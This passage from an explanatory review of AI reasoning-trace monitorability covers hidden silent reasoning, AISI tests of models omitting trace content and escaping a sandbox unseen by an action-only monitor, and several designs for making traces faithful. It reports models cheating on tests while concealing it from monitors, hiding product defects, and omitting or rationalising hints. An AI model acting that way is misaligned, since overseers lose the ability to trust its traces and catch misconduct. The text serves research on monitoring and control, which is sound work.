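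A modest depth is only partly reassuring, because it limits how long a hidden chain of operations can be, but we can infer little from it about how much a well-trained network can do within that length. In the shuffling experiments by He and colleagues, an eight-layer network silently did a task that takes 110 tokens with the written method. Astra could therefore have become much better at silent reasoning even if its depth had hardly changed.

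Critics also disagreed with how OpenAI presented the loss. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI wrote that the main way to avoid harm from a misaligned model in a large deployment is to align the model itself. It valued monitoring mainly because it makes misbehaviour more visible. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), another LessWrong post, generally praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they seem to play down how much monitorability Astra has lost. It also disputes the claim that Astra is the most aligned model. The two complaints are connected because a developer that relies more on alignment needs good evidence of it, and traces had been an important source of that evidence. Pachocki calls monitoring traces OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

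### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured some of these changes and published its results on December 2, 2026. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

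The biggest change was in mathematics without written steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was an estimated 6 minutes. At the pace Redwood Research found, one doubling a year, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about 2.7 years. The two groups used different problems, so we can't place Astra precisely on the earlier trend, but the jump is much larger than a normal year's progress.

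Korbak and colleagues argue that a model would have to write down part of any plan for serious sabotage. Planning a long cyberattack is still a far larger task than forty minutes of competition mathematics, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to it. But an agent that acts many times can reason afresh before each action, so a plan made of small steps may never have to be written out at length.

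AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. The monitor saw only their actions, which is all it could use if a trace contained nothing useful. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts.

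These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. The Mythos 5.2 tested was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The experiment therefore measures what the model could do if it tried, and is much weaker evidence of what it would do in normal use. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful for now, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

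## Can a model be built or trained so that its symbols carry the computation?

Several research groups have tried to design systems that reverse the decline in monitorability. Some of these systems prevent the answer from bypassing the written symbols. Others change the network or its training to make a bypass less likely. The strongest guarantees so far apply to narrow tasks.

### Programs that a solver runs

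The most direct way to close the bypass is to have something other than the model perform the last step, as Somov and colleagues did when they passed completed forms to a tool. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had already done this for whole problems in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model translates a question into a program with comments, and a separate solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to get the answer. If there are 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arrive, the program stores both numbers and adds them. Changing the 3 to a 4 in the program always gives 6, because the interpreter receives only the program and not the question.

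With OpenAI's Codex, the method beat ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 3.4% to 21.4% in relative terms, depending on the type of task, so the guarantee did not reduce overall accuracy.

But the guarantee covers only the steps after the program is written. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim that the translation of the question into a program is interpretable. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model recalls the densities of pears and water, and the solver compares them. If the model had already reached an answer, it could write a density that produces that answer, and the program would look just as reasonable. The program's comments can also mislead, because nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code.

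Later systems divide the work in the same way. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct. If the translation is wrong, the answer still follows from the program, but the program solves a different problem. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the software sends error messages back to the model, which rewrites the program until it runs or time is up. This catches programs that crash, but not ones that run and misstate the problem. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) loosens its logical rules when translation errors, or the question itself, prevent a unique answer. A survey, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), adds that translation can lose information needed to solve a problem, and that the solver's search can grow exponentially as problems get harder.

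### Answering from the trace alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, kept the trace in ordinary language and removed the question before the model answered. The network processes the trace afresh, so it can't use activations that it cached while reading the question either. Training maximises

reward = ln p(a | t) − ln p₀(a | t₀)

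where a is the correct answer, t is the trace, and p is the probability that the model gives to a after reading only t. The terms t₀ and p₀ are the trace and probability from the original, untrained model. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A penalty keeps traces close to what the original model might have written, which discourages private codes.

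The researchers limited traces to between 50 and 150 tokens on these tests, and trained a second version that also had access to the question when it answered.

| Test | Before training | Answers from question and trace | Answers from trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (shorter word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
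| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (mostly recall) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. A likely reason is that the trace has to repeat every part of the question and its options that the answer depends on. On the sums, the original model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, while the trained model wrote out running totals that a reader can check one by one.

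When the researchers deleted or garbled parts of the traces, the version without the question lost 8.9 more points of accuracy on average. We would expect this even if both versions reasoned the same way, because only one could go back to the question. On the sums, both versions depended heavily on the written totals, and the one that could see the question lost slightly more accuracy.

The traces also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message. This is good evidence against a private code. However, a trace that states the answer would help every reader too. Viteri and colleagues reply that the model can't solve a hard problem while reading the question, so it needs the trace to work out the answer. That reply is weaker for recall questions. On MMLU, Goodfire could often identify a model's final choice before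 the model had written any reasoning. Viteri and colleagues accept that a model could reach an answer first and then write a trace to support it. Their method ensures that the trace is enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't show how the model found the answer.

### A state that every computation must use

Another option is to choose the intermediate values in advance and build them into the network. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, did this with two small networks, one of them based on Transformers. The input is four numbers, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15. With "mod 16" meaning the remainder after division by 16, the networks compute

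z2 = (a + b + c) mod 16
z3 = (5 × z2 + d) mod 16
answer = z3 mod 8

The part that computes z3 receives only z2 and d, and the part that gives the answer receives only z3. Each state is one of 16 discrete values. The table shows what should happen for the input (1, 1, 2, 1) when someone changes z2.

| Run | z2 | z3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 21 mod 16 = 5 | 5 |
| z2 changed to 12 | 12 | 61 mod 16 = 13 | 5 |
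| z2 changed to 5 | 5 | 26 mod 16 = 10 | 2 |

Adding 8 to z2 adds 40 to 5 × z2, which raises z3 by 8 (mod 16). The last step gives the same answer for values of z3 that differ by 8, so z2 = 4 and z2 = 12 lead to the same answer even though they produce different values of z3. Someone who checked only whether the answer changed might conclude that the network had ignored z2.

Five networks of the simpler kind and three Transformers all responded to these edits in the way the arithmetic predicts. One more network of each kind then passed all 28,672 intervention cases.

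Belay also wanted the output to show which path the network had taken. Software records z2 during the run and protects the record with a secret key. It then generates short reports that contain interchangeable words, such as "Here" or "Now", and makes some of these words slightly more likely depending on z2. With 24 such word choices per report and eight reports per run, a detector identified the state correctly in both runs of all 128 test pairs, and of another 128 pairs that Belay had sealed before training. The method worked for both kinds of network.

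A person reading the reports would learn much less, because the numbers in them are the same for both runs in a pair. The line for z2 doesn't change when the network uses 12 instead of 4. Only the pattern of words differs, and software adds that pattern after the computation. Belay notes that a separate signed record would be simpler and stronger evidence where someone can store one.

The networks lost no accuracy, but the design depends on knowing the right method beforehand, because Belay trained them on the correct values of z2 and z3 as well as the answers. Three Transformers trained only on answers were also 100% accurate, but in the one that Belay examined, the best probe recovered z2 only 23.8% of the time (chance is about 6%). That network could answer correctly without distinguishing a z2 of 4 from a z2 of 12, since both always give the same answer. But even for z2 mod 8, which does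 affect the answer, the best probe was right only 45.5% of the time.

The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that an architecture can force a network to use named states and make the effects of editing them predictable. It is weak evidence about large language models, because each state here carries only 4 bits and nobody can list in advance the states a model needs to write software or plan a cyberattack. A general model restricted to a predefined list of states would probably lose much of its ability.

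### Writing thoughts while reading

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, let the model choose its own words but changed where it writes them. Their model thinks while it is still reading the question:

1. The network reads a small chunk of the input.
2. An added block, T, turns activations from near the top of the network into a short thought in words or equations, or into nothing if no step is needed.
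3. A second block, C, compresses the thought into a state of fixed size.
4. The network adds this state to the next chunk's vectors near the bottom layer.

If X(i) stands for the vectors of chunk i, H(i) for its activations near the top and S(i) for the state, then

input for chunk i = X(i) + S(i), and S(i+1) = C(T(H(i)))

C receives only the tokens of the thought, so a result can return to the lower layers only as text, whereas Coconut feeds the vector back directly.

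In one problem, a baker makes 10 dozen doughnuts a day and sells them at $2 each, and the model must work out the income for June. It writes 10 × 12 = 120 after reading about the doughnuts, 120 × 2 = 240 after reading the price, and 240 × 30 = 7,200 at the end. A version trained on ordinary written steps also reaches 7,200, but then wrongly multiplies it by 6.

The table compares methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Speeds are relative to ordinary written steps.

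| Method | School arithmetic | Speed | Two-step factual questions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 60.5% | 1.0× | 54.8% | 1.0× |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 2.7× | 54.9% | 1.2× |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 3.1× | 33.7% | 1.1× |
| Direct answer | 34.1% | 5.6× | 33.5% | 1.9× |

Thinking States scored 18 points lower than written steps in arithmetic, partly because the model starts calculating before it reaches the question. In one problem, a building has 15 floors of 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model calculated that there were 120 units and that 90 were occupied. The question, which came last, was how many units per floor were empty, and the model answered 30, the total number of empty units, instead of 2. Repeating the question at the start of the problems the model had got wrong raised overall accuracy to 48.7%.

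The method did better at following a value through many changes. Amos and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 flips of a state with two values, then tested them on sequences of 40 to 100 flips. Thinking States got 100% of the answers right, compared with 64% for written steps.

The model can reach an answer without using its readable thoughts, because attention can still fetch activations from earlier chunks. For example, it might compute 120 internally and never use the 120 it wrote. Changing the written 120 to 130 and checking whether the answer changes would test this. The thoughts also stay close to ordinary solutions because the model was trained to reproduce such solutions step by step. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning as a next stage, which could remove that constraint.

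### Shorter passes for easy tokens

A standard Transformer runs all its layers even when the next token is obvious, such as "talkie" after "walkie-". It can use the spare layers to prepare for later tokens without writing anything. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, want to remove this spare computation so that the model has to write more of its reasoning.

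They add an exit every five layers, with a small component that estimates the probability of stopping there. If the network stops, its current vector goes unchanged to the final step that picks a token. The model first learns to exit where this makes little difference to its predictions. Reinforcement learning then pushes the exits earlier by maximising

reward = task reward − λ × (average exit layer) − β × (divergence from the original model)

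A developer can raise λ to demand shorter passes, at the risk of worse answers.

In tests on Qwen3-4B, the average share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%, while accuracy on questions about what people believe rose from 47% to 55–60%. The cut did no visible harm, but it was tiny. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, an earlier account of the same project by Karthik, Liza and colleagues, reports larger cuts on a 28-layer model, before reinforcement learning was added. Cutting 6.4% of the layers, fewer than two, lowered the coherence of the model's text from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10, and cutting 22.4% lowered it to 1.1.

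A model with two layers removed could still do a lot of hidden computation, as the shuffling experiments by He and colleagues suggest. Because the penalty applies to the average, a model could also still use its full depth where that helped most.

Karthik and colleagues also suggest that a model might write filler that looks like reasoning to gain computing time. The experiments with dots make this a realistic concern. Pavlova and colleagues left the effect on monitorability for later work, so the central prediction that shorter passes lead to more informative traces remains untested.

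A simpler way to shorten passes would be to use a small model and let it write at length. Karthik and colleagues argue that this would take too much compute, because a small model would need far more reinforcement learning to match a larger one.

### Rewarding informative traces

Developers could add a reward for informative traces when training existing models, without changing the network. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor approves of its trace is risky, because training a model not to write problematic reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour, as *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* warns. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses no monitor in training and instead rewards mutual information, which here measures how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

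For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z(1) to z(n), each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

r(i) = (1/length of o(i)) × [ log p(o(i) | x, z(i)) − log( (1/n) Σ p(o(i) | x, z(k)) ) ]

where o(i) is the output that followed trace i, and the sum runs over all n traces. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the trace would earn nothing.

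The training adds a cap on the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces, so that the model improves its worst traces and not only its best. It also limits how far the model may change the output it produces from a given trace. Without this limit, the model could raise the reward by giving its traces new private meanings.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative because of earlier training. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor.

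| | Before | Reward only | Reward and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the share of programs that cheated without being flagged fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed over 60% of the cheating that remained. A further test showed that the model had mainly started writing traces it could already turn into correct code, so the training changed the model's behaviour more than it exposed its existing behaviour.

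The second model was GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a customer-support agent. Invented documents had taught it to hide product defects and had then described a monitor that would punish it for being caught. Training reduced its rate of denying defects from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

For the third, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, this training reduced a language-model judge's rating of the traces' completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, a mathematics test, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Anwar and colleagues say the reward recovered most or all of the lost monitorability across the three models, but that description fits the customer-support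 model much better than the other two.

The main drawback is longer traces. Training GPT-OSS-20B, which had not been deliberately degraded, lengthened its traces on ethical questions from about 33 sentences to 61. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose only from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error.

An informative trace may also reveal little about a model's motives. A trace that contained a full draft of the output but no reasons would still score very well. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and others, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), showed that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may fail to extract what the trace contains. Anwar and colleagues also say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn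 to manipulate its traces.

### Training for shorter traces

Developers pay for every token a model writes, so they often train for shorter traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed length. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. The last compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each correct one a bonus proportional to

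0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

For correct attempts of 200, 500 and 800 tokens, this gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

The traces became less useful to predictors in 11 of 15 settings, but this loss correlated much more strongly with the drop in the consistency of the models' answers (0.87) than with the drop in trace length (0.46). For Qwen3-8B, a fixed cut-off shortened traces by 42% without making them less useful, and the comparison between attempts shortened them by 65% and made them slightly more useful.

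When a model adjusted its answer to please the user, the monitor's g-mean² never fell by more than 0.08. When the hint was a misleading remark in a medical question, it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, but only under the tightest length target. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor, but here monitorability depended on how far training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length. One model whose traces had been heavily shortened scored 0.49, even though it wrote more than another that scored 0.83. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer texts during reinforcement learning may reduce gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance.

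Some of the shortened traces stopped mentioning the hint. When Qwen3-8B's answer matched the hint, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in 40% of cases, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the hint but presented it as support for its own conclusion, for instance by writing that colleagues had "correctly" identified the answer. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.
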